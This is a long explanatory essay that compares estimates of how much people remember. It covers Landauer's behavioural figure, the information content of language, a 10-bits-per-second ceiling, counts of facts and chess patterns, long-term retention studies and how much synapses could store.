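In 1988, the journal that had published Landauer's estimate printed a response by Hunter, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*, which Mollica and Piantadosi call a detailed critique. Hunter's title implies that the estimates bear on the mind's capacities. Landauer replied in the same issue with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), denying that he had measured capacity.

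Multiplying two bits per second by forty years estimates how much a person has accumulated, but not how much more they could store. Tests of performance also don't reveal how much of the brain's storage those memories take up, since a person could store a telephone number in one place or in a thousand and recite the same digits. Landauer assumed that the brain's hardware could store far more than people functionally need, and he speculated that this surplus is what allows people to retrieve facts so flexibly.

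The abstract of Landauer's 1986 paper gives about 10^9 bits, but later writers credit him with much larger numbers. Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, says he estimated the brain's lifetime storage capacity at 10^13 to 10^14 bits, and that this agrees with figures based on synapses. The slides of a university lecture, *Long-Term Memory*, cite the 1986 paper for a range of 10^12 to 10^15 bits. Both ranges look like the hardware estimates that Landauer set out to avoid, and someone may have attributed one of those to him by mistake.

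The mistake matters for Knight because he uses the number as independent support. He argues that the brain cannot be a digital computer because specifying a lifetime of conscious experience would take 9.46 × 10^15 bits, more than the brain's synapses can hold. He assumes 200,000 bits for everything a person senses at one moment, and fifteen moments a second for a hundred years. That is three million bits per second, whereas Landauer found that people retain two bits per second.

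Knight accepts that people don't remember most of those moments. He includes them because each experience depends in some small way on all the earlier ones. But something can depend on its whole history without recording it. For example, a bank balance is a single number that depends on every payment since the account was opened.

### How much of it is language

Landauer's total covers everything a person remembers. In 2019, the cognitive scientists Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi used rough calculations in the style of the physicist Enrico Fermi to estimate how much of that information a native English speaker needs for the language alone.

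For each part of the language, Mollica and Piantadosi estimate how uncertain a learner is before learning and how uncertain they are afterwards. The difference is the information that the learner has gained:

information gained = H(before) − H(after),

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits. Their best guess for the whole language is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes.

| Part of the language | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
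|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sounds of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

Speech sounds are the simplest example of the method. One difference between "p" and "b" is the delay before the vocal cords start to vibrate. Mollica and Piantadosi assume that a learner starts by treating every delay between −200 and 200 milliseconds as equally likely and ends up with a bell curve around the right value. Learning this takes 3 bits for sounds like "p" and 5 bits for sounds like "b". They assume 15 bits for each consonant (three such cues at 5 bits each) and 15 bits for each vowel, which gives 750 bits for 50 sounds.

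The estimate for the sounds of words assumes a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms, close to the 42,000 lemmas in the Ghent count. The number of bits per word depends on how predictable the word is to someone who knows the sound patterns of English. An average word takes 43 bits if the person knows only how common each sound is, and 33 if they know which sounds tend to follow one another. It takes 24 bits if they take account of the two sounds before each one, and 16 if they take account of three. The first two figures, from the cruder models, fall within Landauer's range of 30 to 50 bits per word.

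Mollica and Piantadosi then guess 10 bits per word, lower than anything they measured, because their estimates were falling steeply. They leave out the bits needed to learn the sound patterns, which they expect to be far fewer than the bits needed for the whole vocabulary. That assumption is safe for the frequencies of fifty sounds, but less safe for the version that records what follows every run of three sounds.

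Word meanings make up 96% of the total, and the estimate for them depends on the boldest assumptions. Mollica and Piantadosi picture all possible meanings as a cloud in a space with many dimensions, and a single word's meaning as a much smaller cloud inside it. Somebody who learns "accordion" learns that it refers to things in one small region, though they may not be sure whether a concertina counts. The smaller that region is compared with the whole cloud, the more they have learned.

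To find out how much it shrinks, the researchers took 10,000 random nouns from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. They compared each noun's distance to its near neighbours with its distance to remote ones. Doing this in several ways gave estimates of 0.5 to 2 bits for each dimension of the space. Other researchers had estimated that the space has 100 to 500 dimensions. With 1 bit for each of 300 dimensions, a meaning takes 300 bits and 40,000 meanings take 12 million bits.

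The formula in the preprint of Mollica and Piantadosi's paper appears to be off by a factor of two. It gives the information in a meaning as (N/2) × log(R/r), where N is the number of dimensions, R the spread of the whole space and r the spread of one word. They describe R and r as standard deviations, and for those the difference in entropy is N × log(R/r). The correction would turn 12 million bits into 24 million, which is still within their range and changes little in a calculation that aims only at the right order of magnitude.

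Their lower bound for meaning assumes instead that a child is born with all 40,000 concepts, a view close to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, and only has to work out which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000! ways to pair them (the product of all the whole numbers up to 40,000), and picking the right one takes log2(40,000!) = 553,809 bits. That is just under 14 bits for each label, and by the best guess the concepts themselves need about twenty times as much.

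Mollica and Piantadosi asked 251 online participants which of two words was more common. From the answers, they estimated that people store 2 bits of frequency information per word, enough to sort words into four levels from rare to common. A complete ranking would take another 553,809 bits. They estimated about 700 bits for grammar, and even the upper bound is a tiny part of their total estimate.

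The best guess implies that a child who learns the language over 18 years takes in about 1,900 bits of it a day, which would take sixteen minutes at Landauer's rate. The total is about an eightieth of his 10^9 bits, so if both estimates are roughly right, knowledge of a language is a small part of what an adult remembers.

The estimate of 300 bits per word covers only how precisely a person knows what the word applies to. The 1.5 megabytes therefore exclude other facts, such as what an accordion costs or who in the village plays one.

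### Ten bits per second

Landauer measured what people still knew after a delay. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister looked more broadly at how fast people take in, think about or act on information of any kind. They reviewed nearly a century of measurements and estimated a rate of about 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister count how many different things a person could have done in a given time and take the logarithm. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. The keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Zheng and Meister treat how hard the typist strikes each key as noise because it makes no difference to the task.

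Tasks in which people take in information before they move can show whether finger speed limits the rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. In memory contests, one champion recalled 1,467 binary digits after studying them for five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Another memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has 52! possible orders, or about 2^226, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second.

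Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a measured range of about 5 to 20 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's list also includes higher rates, such as 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, 28 to 45 for reading English and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in half a second. Ten bits per second is a fair summary of the slower half of the list, but it could be four or five times too low for some of the most ordinary activities.

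Zheng and Meister use the rate of 10 bits per second to estimate the most a person could learn. Someone who took in information at that rate every second for a hundred years would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. The human genome adds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, even if each of its 3 billion bases separately controlled some part of the brain's development. By this estimate, the genome and a lifetime of learning together supply the brain with less than 5 gigabytes of information.

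*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* calculates that a person who took in 10 bits per second for a hundred years would store 3 × 10^10 bits. It describes this person as learning as fast as a speed-card champion, but the champion's rate was 17.7 bits per second, which would give 5.6 × 10^10 bits, or 7 gigabytes. At 50 bits per second, the rate of the fastest object recognition, the total would be about 20 gigabytes. These figures are all upper limits, because nobody studies for a century without sleeping or remembers everything they study. Landauer's estimate of what people actually retain is about thirty times lower than 3 × 10^10 bits, which is consistent with an upper limit.

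Zheng and Meister answer several objections, including the claim that some people have photographic memory. They argue that anyone who had it would win every memory contest. A 1970 report did describe a person who could combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots seen on different days, after studying each for two minutes. This would have required taking in close to 100 bits per second, but no supporting reports have followed. They also discuss an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he had correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have acquired 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second.

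Many people feel that they see a whole scene in detail at a glance, which would take far more than 10 bits. Zheng and Meister call this an illusion. People can see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, but because they find detail wherever they look, they assume they were seeing it all along. Dinner guests who close their eyes and try to describe the table find that they took in little of it.

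The hardest objection for Zheng and Meister to answer is that people may learn without noticing. They consider experiments in which kittens grew up among vertical stripes and their visual systems adapted. The kittens saw edge orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this restriction perfectly would take only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural scenes take similarly few bits to learn, because they are the same all over the visual field and the brain needs to learn them only once.

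### Why slow behaviour may not mean a small memory

The kitten argument works for the angles of edges, which a few numbers can describe, but it is much weaker for what people learn about particular things. General statistics of scenes do not determine what a familiar face looks like, and Jenkins and colleagues estimate that a person knows about 5,000 faces. Zheng and Meister would say that people learn each face through ordinary attention, at 10 bits per second or less. That may be true, but the results from kittens are not evidence for it.

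There is some evidence that people learn things outside the task at hand. In a study by Kuhbandner and colleagues, students watching for repeated words still remembered nearly half of the pictures behind the words after seeing each for one second. In Landauer's model of random codes, this requires about seven bits per picture. Measuring only the students' occasional reports of repeated words would have missed these bits. The rate is still below Zheng and Meister's ceiling of 10 bits per second, but the result shows that much more information can enter memory than a person's behaviour at the time contains.

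Brady and colleagues' study of memory for objects comes close to the same ceiling by a different method. Their viewers stored 17.8 bits about each object in three seconds, or 5.9 bits per second, nearly three times Landauer's rate. Their rate rose from 4.6 only because the researchers tested two more kinds of detail. It might have risen again if they had also asked about each object's colour or position on the screen. Tests like this measure only the distinctions the experimenter thought to ask about, whereas a ceiling has to cover every distinction a person could have made.

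The ceiling would be too low if people unconsciously stored even a tiny fraction of what their senses take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 megabits per second. If one millionth of that left a lasting trace without passing through conscious thought, it would add 100 bits per second, ten times what they allow for everything. They concede that this is conceptually possible, but say nobody has proposed a convincing mechanism. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who admired the paper, described its finding to Scientific American as a speed limit on "our conscious thoughts", which is a narrower claim than a limit on learning.

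Even if the limit of 3 × 10^10 bits on what people take in through their senses is correct, it does not limit how much space their memories take up. People constantly store conclusions they could work out again, and several versions of the same story. For example, someone who knows how to multiply gains no information, in the strict sense, by memorising that 12 × 12 = 144, because the answer already follows from what they know. But they have to store it if they want to answer at once.

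## How many facts people know

No study has counted the facts in a person's memory the way vocabulary studies count words. Vocabulary researchers can sample from a list of words, but nobody has a list of all the facts a person might know. Even with a list, researchers would have to separate the facts people have stored from the ones they work out when asked.

*GPTKB v1.5* (2025) is the closest thing to a list of facts. It contains 100 million statements about 6.1 million entities, collected by repeatedly questioning the language model GPT-4.1, and about three-quarters of the statements are true. People tested on a random sample of them would probably be asked mostly about names they had never come across, so estimates of how many facts people know rest on indirect evidence.

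### What people list when asked

Psychologists collect "property norms" by naming a concept and asking people to list what is true of it. The most widely used set, which Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005, covers 541 living and non-living things, such as dogs and chairs. About 725 people took part, with thirty describing each concept, and the researchers kept a property only if at least five of the thirty listed it.

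Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, did the same in Britain for 638 concepts. Their 123 volunteers worked online in sessions of about an hour. Each session covered 30 concepts, at about two minutes each, and volunteers had to give at least five properties per concept. The two sets share 415 concepts. Under the five-person rule, the British lists contain an average of 14.4 properties per concept and McRae's contain 12.2, not counting category statements such as "is a bird".

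The answers for "turtle" show how much these lists miss. In the raw answers, before the researchers merged similar ones, 23 of the 30 people wrote that a turtle has a shell and 18 wrote that it swims. Only four mentioned a tail, three mentioned a beak, and one wrote that turtles are cold-blooded. Most of the people who left out the tail presumably knew that turtles have one, but didn't think of it or stopped once they had written enough.

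People also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (2023) gives the example that tigers have DNA, breathe and are alive, which people don't usually list. Some researchers therefore add a second stage, in which people judge whether each property is true of each concept. This quickly becomes too much work. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) covers 8,200 properties, which makes 6.4 million pairs. At two seconds each, one person would need about 3,600 hours, so the researchers had language models judge the pairs.

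In other ways the lists overstate what one person has stored. They pool the answers of 30 people, each of whom had to supply only five. The researchers also split compound answers, so "has a long neck" became "has a long neck" and "has a neck", although anyone who knows the first can infer the second. The number of properties listed for a concept also depends on the procedure. Across the 415 concepts that appear in both sets, the counts correlate at only 0.35, so a concept with a long list in one set often has a shorter one in the other.

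Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell extended the method to 4,436 concepts in *English Semantic Feature Production Norms* (2019). A 20-year-old knows about 42,000 words, roughly ten times as many. If each word had 14 properties, the total would be about 590,000 facts. Fourteen properties is probably too low for familiar things and too high for words that people barely know.

### Common sense written out by hand

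Marvin Minsky (2000) pointed out in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* that much of people's commonsense knowledge has never been recorded, because it has always seemed too obvious to describe. He borrowed an example from Douglas Lenat, another artificial intelligence researcher. Anyone who hears "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips" understands that Fred is the one who wants chips, that he means potato chips and not wood chips, and that he expects them within minutes.

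In 1984, Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense in a logical language that a computer could reason with. According to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), his team had entered tens of millions of statements and rules by hand by 2023, which took 2,000 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is four million hours, or about six entries per hour of work if "tens of millions" means 25 million.

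That total would have been far larger if Lenat's team had not generalised each piece of knowledge before entering it. They might enter a fact once for all physical objects, for example, instead of once for each kind. They estimated that this reduced the work from a trillion hours to a few million. Generalising also makes the number of statements a poor guide to how many facts the system can supply. Cyc could produce tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning, or about a thousand for every statement that someone had typed in.

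The number of statements in Cyc is not an estimate of what one person knows. Lenat aimed at knowledge that practically everyone in modern America shares, including household chemistry and famous films, so Cyc leaves out what people know about their own families and jobs. But a logical system may need separate statements for things that a person takes in as a whole. Nobody can work out what share of common sense Cyc covers, because that would require a complete list of what people know, which doesn't exist. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) describes a project still working towards a comprehensive collection, and reports that researchers haven't settled how far a system could get with something simpler.

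ConceptNet grew out of a cheaper approach, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that from 1999 invited volunteers to type in everyday facts as ordinary sentences. Its successors combined these with dictionaries and other databases. The 2017 version had about 21 million links between 8 million words and phrases in many languages. Many of those links record that two words are related or that one translates the other, so the 21 million is not a count of facts about the world.

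### How many patterns a chess master knows

Psychologists have also tried to count what an expert has stored in a single field, most thoroughly in chess. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, a master can reconstruct nearly all of it from memory, while a beginner can place only a few pieces. When the pieces are arranged at random, most of the master's advantage disappears. The usual explanation is that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, so they need to remember only a few groups instead of two dozen separate pieces.

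In 1973, Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a computer program to estimate how many patterns of pieces a chess master would have to know. When shown a new position, the program picked out the patterns it had learned, kept a short list of labels for them, and rebuilt the board from the list. It put back more pieces as it learned more patterns. Simon and Gilmartin had taught it far fewer patterns than a master would need, so they extrapolated to a master's level of recall and arrived at between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns.

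The estimate for chess masters depends on what counts as the same pattern. If masters could recognise a group of pieces anywhere on the board, they would need to store far fewer patterns. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon reported that players found positions harder to remember in mirror image, which suggests that players store each group together with its place on the board. Their comparison of a simulation with the players' results supported the usual estimate of about 50,000 patterns. A later program of theirs used about 300,000 patterns to match the performance of masters.

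These are the numbers of patterns that particular programs needed to match human performance, and a program that stored patterns differently might need more or fewer. Patterns also aren't facts, although a strong player presumably connects many of them with good moves. Still, if 50,000 is roughly right, a master has learned about as many chess patterns as an educated adult knows words. Few people study anything as intensively as a master studies chess, so expertise probably adds less than this to what most people know.

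### Two guesses at the total

Minsky guessed how much everyday knowledge a person has in *PART VI. COMMON SENSE* (2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*. He reasoned that people know thousands of words, each linked to as many as a thousand other items, and hundreds of uses and properties of thousands of common objects. He thought they know thousands of facts about each of the ten or more people they know best, hundreds about each of a hundred or more others, and ten or more about each of up to a thousand. From this he supposed that a person knows perhaps a million things in each important area, or "realm". He found it easy to think of a dozen realms but hard to think of a hundred, and concluded that a machine with humanlike reasoning "might only need a few dozen millions of items of knowledge".

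Minsky's own figures for knowledge of people come to less than a million. Knowing 1,000 things about each of 10 people, 100 about each of 100, and 10 about each of 1,000 adds up to 30,000. More generous numbers (5,000 about each of 50 people, 500 about each of 500, and 50 about each of 1,000) give 550,000. His realms of knowledge also overlap. He found about ten, including the spatial, social and economic realms, in a story about one telephone call, so adding up the realms could count the same knowledge several times.

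Minsky cited Landauer's finding that people retain about two bits per second as a reason to expect a modest total. But his guess looks slightly too high if people store only 10^9 bits in all, as Landauer estimated. Storing 36 million items in that space would leave about 28 bits for each, and it takes about 31 bits just to pick two concepts from a vocabulary of 42,000 words.

In *Unifying Computing and Cognition* (2008), the computer scientist Gerry Wolff roughly estimated the size of a person's knowledge to check whether the brain could hold it under his theory of how neurons store information. He based the estimate on the Encyclopaedia Britannica. An average person knows only a small part of the encyclopaedia but also knows many things it leaves out, such as how to ride a bicycle and how the local football team is doing. Wolff assumed that these extra things are roughly equal in amount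 to the parts the person doesn't know, which would make the person's knowledge about as large as the encyclopaedia. The encyclopaedia fitted on two CDs, and he put its size at 1,300 megabytes compressed, or about 4,000 megabytes uncompressed. He gave the same figure again in *The SP theory of intelligence and the representation and processing of knowledge* (2018).

Wolff had no evidence that the two amounts are equal, and he called the result very approximate. The result looks too high. Even the compressed figure is 1,300 megabytes, or about 10^10 bits, which is ten times Landauer's estimate. At 46 bits for a short statement like "dogs can swim", that is enough for about 226 million statements. Someone who lived to 80 would have to learn one every seven or eight waking seconds and forget none. The CDs probably also held pictures, which take up far more space than text.

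### How much people keep of what they learn

People forget many of the facts they learn, so the number they know at any age depends on how long facts stay in memory. School subjects are useful for studying this because researchers can find out what people learned and when. Harry Bahrick tested people on Spanish they had learned at school up to 50 years earlier. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991) recount in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education* that scores dropped quickly for about six years, stayed stable until about 35 years after the course, and then declined again. Bahrick called the knowledge that lasted through the stable period "permastore".

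People who had taken more Spanish courses and earned better grades still scored 80% on some tests after 50 years, although most had hardly practised. In an earlier study, Bahrick and two colleagues tested how well 392 people remembered their high-school classmates. Those who had left school up to 15 years earlier recognised about 90% of names and faces, and face recognition did not drop markedly until after 35 years.

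Ulric Neisser, another psychologist, doubted that people had kept the individual facts. He suggested that they keep a general outline of a subject and use it to reconstruct details or guess well on tests. If he was right, people work out some of what looks like stored knowledge when they need it. They should also forget isolated details, such as names, faster than ideas that fit the outline.

Conway and colleagues tested that prediction with 373 people who had taken the same Open University course in cognitive psychology between 3 and 125 months earlier. People forgot researchers' names faster than concepts, while their scores for general facts and research methods were about the same however long ago they had taken the course. This fits Neisser's account, but people may simply have learned the general facts better in the first place. People who had never studied the subject scored no better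 than chance, so common sense alone could not explain the results.

American Educator's *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* (2015) reports that these former students recognised names and concepts with 80% accuracy after three months and 65% after three years, with little decline after that. The questions had two possible answers, so correcting for guessing lowers the scores to 60% and 30%. By three years, people had therefore lost half of what they knew at three months. The researchers tested different people at each interval, and about half were volunteers, who may have remembered more than average.

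Using knowledge seems to preserve it. American Educator describes a study in which MIT students retook a first-year mechanics exam as seniors. Biology majors had lost about 55% of their ability to solve the problems, but physics majors had lost none. Bahrick tested more than 1,000 people on high-school algebra, which some had taken as many as 74 years earlier. Most eventually forgot most of it, but people who had gone on to courses beyond calculus showed no loss even 50 years after their last mathematics course. Those people may have been better at mathematics to begin with, so the extra courses may not explain the whole difference.

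Some forgotten facts also leave traces. Researchers gave former missionaries to Japan and Korea 16 words they had once known but could no longer remember, along with 16 invented words. The missionaries learned the old words much more quickly, even though some had been home for decades. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case, in which the psychologist Richard Atkinson relearned lists of adjectives he had memorised 67 years earlier for his doctoral research. He correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in their original order and 1.6 in a scrambled order, though he didn't realise he had seen the words before. Maxcey and colleagues call the result only suggestive, because it comes from one person and could be due to chance.

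Someone may therefore fail to recall a word but still show some memory of it when relearning it. A review of experiments on school learning, also cited by American Educator, found an average loss of 28% on recall tests and 16% on recognition tests, mostly over fairly short periods.

### One to ten million

A simple calculation gives a range for the total. The Ghent counts of words and set phrases suggest a round number of 50,000 concepts for an adult. If a person knows between 20 and 200 facts about each, they know

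50,000 × 20 = 1 million to 50,000 × 200 = 10 million facts.

The figure of 20 is slightly higher than the number of properties in the norms, to allow for properties people leave out. The figure of 200 is in line with Minsky's guess that people know hundreds of uses and properties of common objects.

The number of facts per concept is the least certain input. Nobody has measured it, and the values used in this calculation vary by a factor of ten, while the number of concepts might be wrong by a factor of two. It also depends on which facts a researcher counts as stored and which as following from others.

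People also know much more about some concepts than others, which an average doesn't show. Someone may know hundreds of facts about dogs but only that a farrier has something to do with horses. The table shows how the total changes if people know a lot about a small share of their concepts and little about the rest.

| Well-known concepts | Other concepts | Total facts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 with 500 facts each | 45,000 with 10 facts each | 2.95 million |
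| 5,000 with 500 facts each | 45,000 with 2 facts each | 2.59 million |
| 2,000 with 500 facts each | 48,000 with 10 facts each | 1.48 million |

Assuming 2 facts per little-known concept instead of 10 lowers the estimated total by only 12%, whereas assuming 2,000 well-known concepts instead of 5,000 halves it. A study that measured how much people know about a few thousand well-known concepts would therefore improve the estimate more than one that covered the whole vocabulary in less detail.

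The calculation may also count some facts twice. A fact links at least two concepts, so "dogs chase cats" could appear under both "dog" and "cat". If every fact appeared under two of the 50,000 concepts, the estimate would halve to between 500,000 and 5 million.

One rough check is how fast people would have to learn. To know a million facts at 20, a person would have to gain one lasting fact every seven waking minutes since birth. For ten million, it would be one every 42 seconds, which seems fast, especially as people forget much of what they learn. At 46 bits per fact, one to ten million facts would take up between 5% and 46% of Landauer's 10^9 bits. The upper figure leaves only about half for everything else a person remembers, including faces, places and tunes. Both checks make the lower half of the range more plausible, but neither rules out the top.

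Facts about a person's own life are extra, because the 50,000 concepts are kinds of things and exclude individuals. Minsky's numbers would add between 30,000 and 550,000 facts about other people. He gave no numbers for facts about the places, belongings and events a person remembers, such as which stair creaks or who came to a wedding.

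## How much the brain's synapses could store

The estimates of words, faces, pictures and facts are all based on what people can do. Neuroscientists can also estimate how much the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells (neurons), could hold. Experience strengthens or weakens synapses. If the brain can set a synapse to any of several distinct strengths, each synapse can store a few bits.

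### Neurons times synapses times bits

The usual calculation multiplies three numbers:

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 7,000 synapses per neuron × 4.7 bits per synapse ≈ 2.8 × 10^15 bits.

That is about 350 terabytes, or 2.8 million times the 10^9 bits that Landauer estimated from behaviour.

The number of synapses is very uncertain. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) calculated how much computer storage a complete map of human synapses would need, allowing for 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. The table shows how the total changes over that range, assuming 8.6 × 10^10 neurons.

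| Synapses per neuron | 1 bit each (an on/off switch) | 3 bits each | 4.7 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.6 × 10^13 | 2.6 × 10^14 | 4.0 × 10^14 |
| 7,000 | 6.0 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^15 |
| 30,000 | 2.6 × 10^15 | 7.7 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^16 |

Even the smallest total is 86,000 times Landauer's figure, so better counts of neurons and synapses would not close the gap.

A total in bits is not the number of things a brain could tell apart. In *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, Nikolić (2015) assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron and calculated a capacity of 4.6 × 10^14 bits, which he treated as about 2.4 × 10^15 different states. Since English has roughly 2 × 10^18 possible five-word sentences of one common pattern, he concluded that a brain relying on this store alone could not tell most of them apart. But 61 bits are enough to give each sentence its own code. The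 brain he describes would run out of space only if it stored a separate response to each sentence in advance.

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann estimated the brain's memory at about 2.8 × 10^20 bits, 100,000 times the total for synapses. He assumed that each of 10^10 neurons takes in 14 bits per second over a sixty-year life of 2 × 10^9 seconds, and that the brain never truly erases anything. Merkle describes this as a count of all the impulses the brain conducts in a lifetime and considers it almost certainly too high. The figure is so much larger because it counts the signals the brain transmits rather than what its synapses can store.

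### How researchers measured the bits in a synapse

The figure of 4.7 bits comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images of thin slices to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus about six thousandths of a millimetre across. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs on the branches (dendrites) through which a neuron receives signals. A stronger synapse has a larger spine head, so the researchers used its volume as a measure of strength.

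The number of strengths a synapse can have depends on how precisely the brain sets them. Bartol and colleagues estimated this precision from cases where one neuron's output fibre, or axon, makes two synapses on the same dendrite. The two synapses have received the same signals, so they should end up equally strong, and any difference between them indicates how imprecise the process is. The team found 17 such pairs in three rats and compared the volumes of their spines, the small bumps on the dendrite where the synapses sit. In a typical pair, the standard deviation of the two volumes was only 8.3% of their mean. For spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, the figure was 39%, and they were no more alike than spines paired at random.

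The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues divided this range into steps, each wide enough that a spine meant for the middle of a step would fall inside it 69% of the time. With a variation of 8.3%, each step has to be about 17% larger than the one before, so the number of steps is

log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26.

Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log2(26), or 4.7 bits. Using a stricter 76% instead of 69% makes little difference, giving 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. Bartol and colleagues regard 4.7 bits as a minimum for these synapses, because errors in measuring the spines would make the pairs look less alike than they are.

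### Later measurements

Several of the same researchers reanalysed the block in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They had found that the earlier method was sensitive to outliers, because it assumes that spines fill the whole range of sizes without gaps. Adding one very large spine from another sample would raise the count from 26 sizes to 39.

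In the new method, they sorted 288 spine heads by volume and started a group with the smallest. They added larger spines until one differed from the smallest by more than the typical difference within a pair, and that spine started the next group. This gave 24 groups. By this estimate each synapse holds 4.1 bits. It would hold log2(24), or 4.59 bits, if spines were spread evenly among the groups, but some sizes are more common than others. The standard error of the 24 is 5.4, partly because the new analysis used only ten pairs, but bits grow with the logarithm of the number of sizes, so even 39 sizes would come to only 5.3 bits.

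The Salk Institute's announcement of the result, *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), quotes the senior researcher, Terrence Sejnowski, as saying that the brain can store "10 times more information than we previously thought". Yet the new figures are slightly below the 2015 figure, and only four to five times the single bit that an on/off switch would hold. The announcement also attributes 4.1 to 4.6 bits to each of the 24 size categories, whereas Samavat and colleagues estimated that amount for each synapse.

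Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published measurements from several mammals, including humans, and estimated 2 to 3 bits per spine from volume and surface area. They worked from the overall spread of sizes and an assumed level of random fluctuation rather than from matched pairs. Using 2 to 3 bits instead of 4.7 would lower the standard total to 1.2 to 1.8 × 10^15 bits.

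The number of bits per synapse also varies within one brain. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) found differences between regions of the hippocampus. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* found that storage capacity increased on one side of the hippocampus in adult rats after researchers stimulated that side to strengthen its synapses. The standard calculation, however, applies one number from a small piece of rat hippocampus to every synapse in the human brain.

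### Why the total is not a measure of what people know

Spine sizes show how many strengths synapses can have, but not whether those strengths record anything a person has learned. Karbowski and Urban found that spine lengths and head diameters in the human hippocampus had nearly the same distribution at every age from 2 to 71. Measured by spine size, a toddler's synapses hold about as much information as a 71-year-old's, despite decades less learning. The sizes were also almost as random as their average allowed, and this measure counts random variation as information just as it counts the effects of learning.

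The brain also can't read a synapse as precisely as a microscope can. When a signal arrives, a synapse often fails to release any of the chemical that would pass it on. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse with a 10% chance of release would have to average over about 1,300 signals to reach the precision they observed, which would take 22 minutes at one signal per second. People recognise a face in less than a second, so they can't be using the full precision of every synapse involved. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes what an ideal observer could learn by inspecting each synapse from what a network can store and reliably retrieve through its own signals.

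Some synapses store the same information as others. In the pairs that Bartol and colleagues measured, the size of one spine predicts the size of the other, so the two together hold about 4.7 bits instead of 9.4. Only 20 of the 287 complete spines in the main block belonged to such pairs, though the block was too small to include partners further along the same axon. If the brain also keeps copies of a memory in separate places, as Merkle's remark about its redundancy suggests, the total would fall much further.

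Memories can also interfere with one another, because a synapse that changes to record something new may lose part of what it held before. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* modelled synapses with only two strengths. In large groups, it was best for each new memory to change only a small fraction of the synapses. Even then, the information stored grew only with the square root of the number of synapses, so a hundred times as many would hold ten times as much. The brain could reduce this loss by keeping memories in separate groups of synapses, so the square root probably does not apply to the brain as a whole. But an estimate that multiplies the bits per synapse by the number of synapses ignores the loss from interference.

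Many synapses also do things other than store facts and events, such as control breathing and balance. Some of them store skills, which Landauer's figure leaves out, so skills may account for part of the gap between his figure and the total capacity of the synapses.

The brain could also store more than this total, which covers only the strength of synapses. A neuron can also store information by where it grows a new synapse. If it could choose among 1,000 places, the choice could store up to log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, which is about twice as much as the strength stores. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* reports that synapses in a model network interact, so a group can hold information that its members do not hold separately. Samavat and colleagues add that chemical changes inside cells might store more.

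### What the surplus might be for

With 6 × 10^14 synapses, the brain has about 600,000 for each of the 10^9 bits that Landauer thought people retain. He thought this surplus might make retrieval flexible. A telephone directory sorted by surname is of little use to someone who has only the number. A second copy sorted by number solves the problem but doubles the paper without adding information. People can reach the same memory from a name, a face or a smell, which may require similar duplication.

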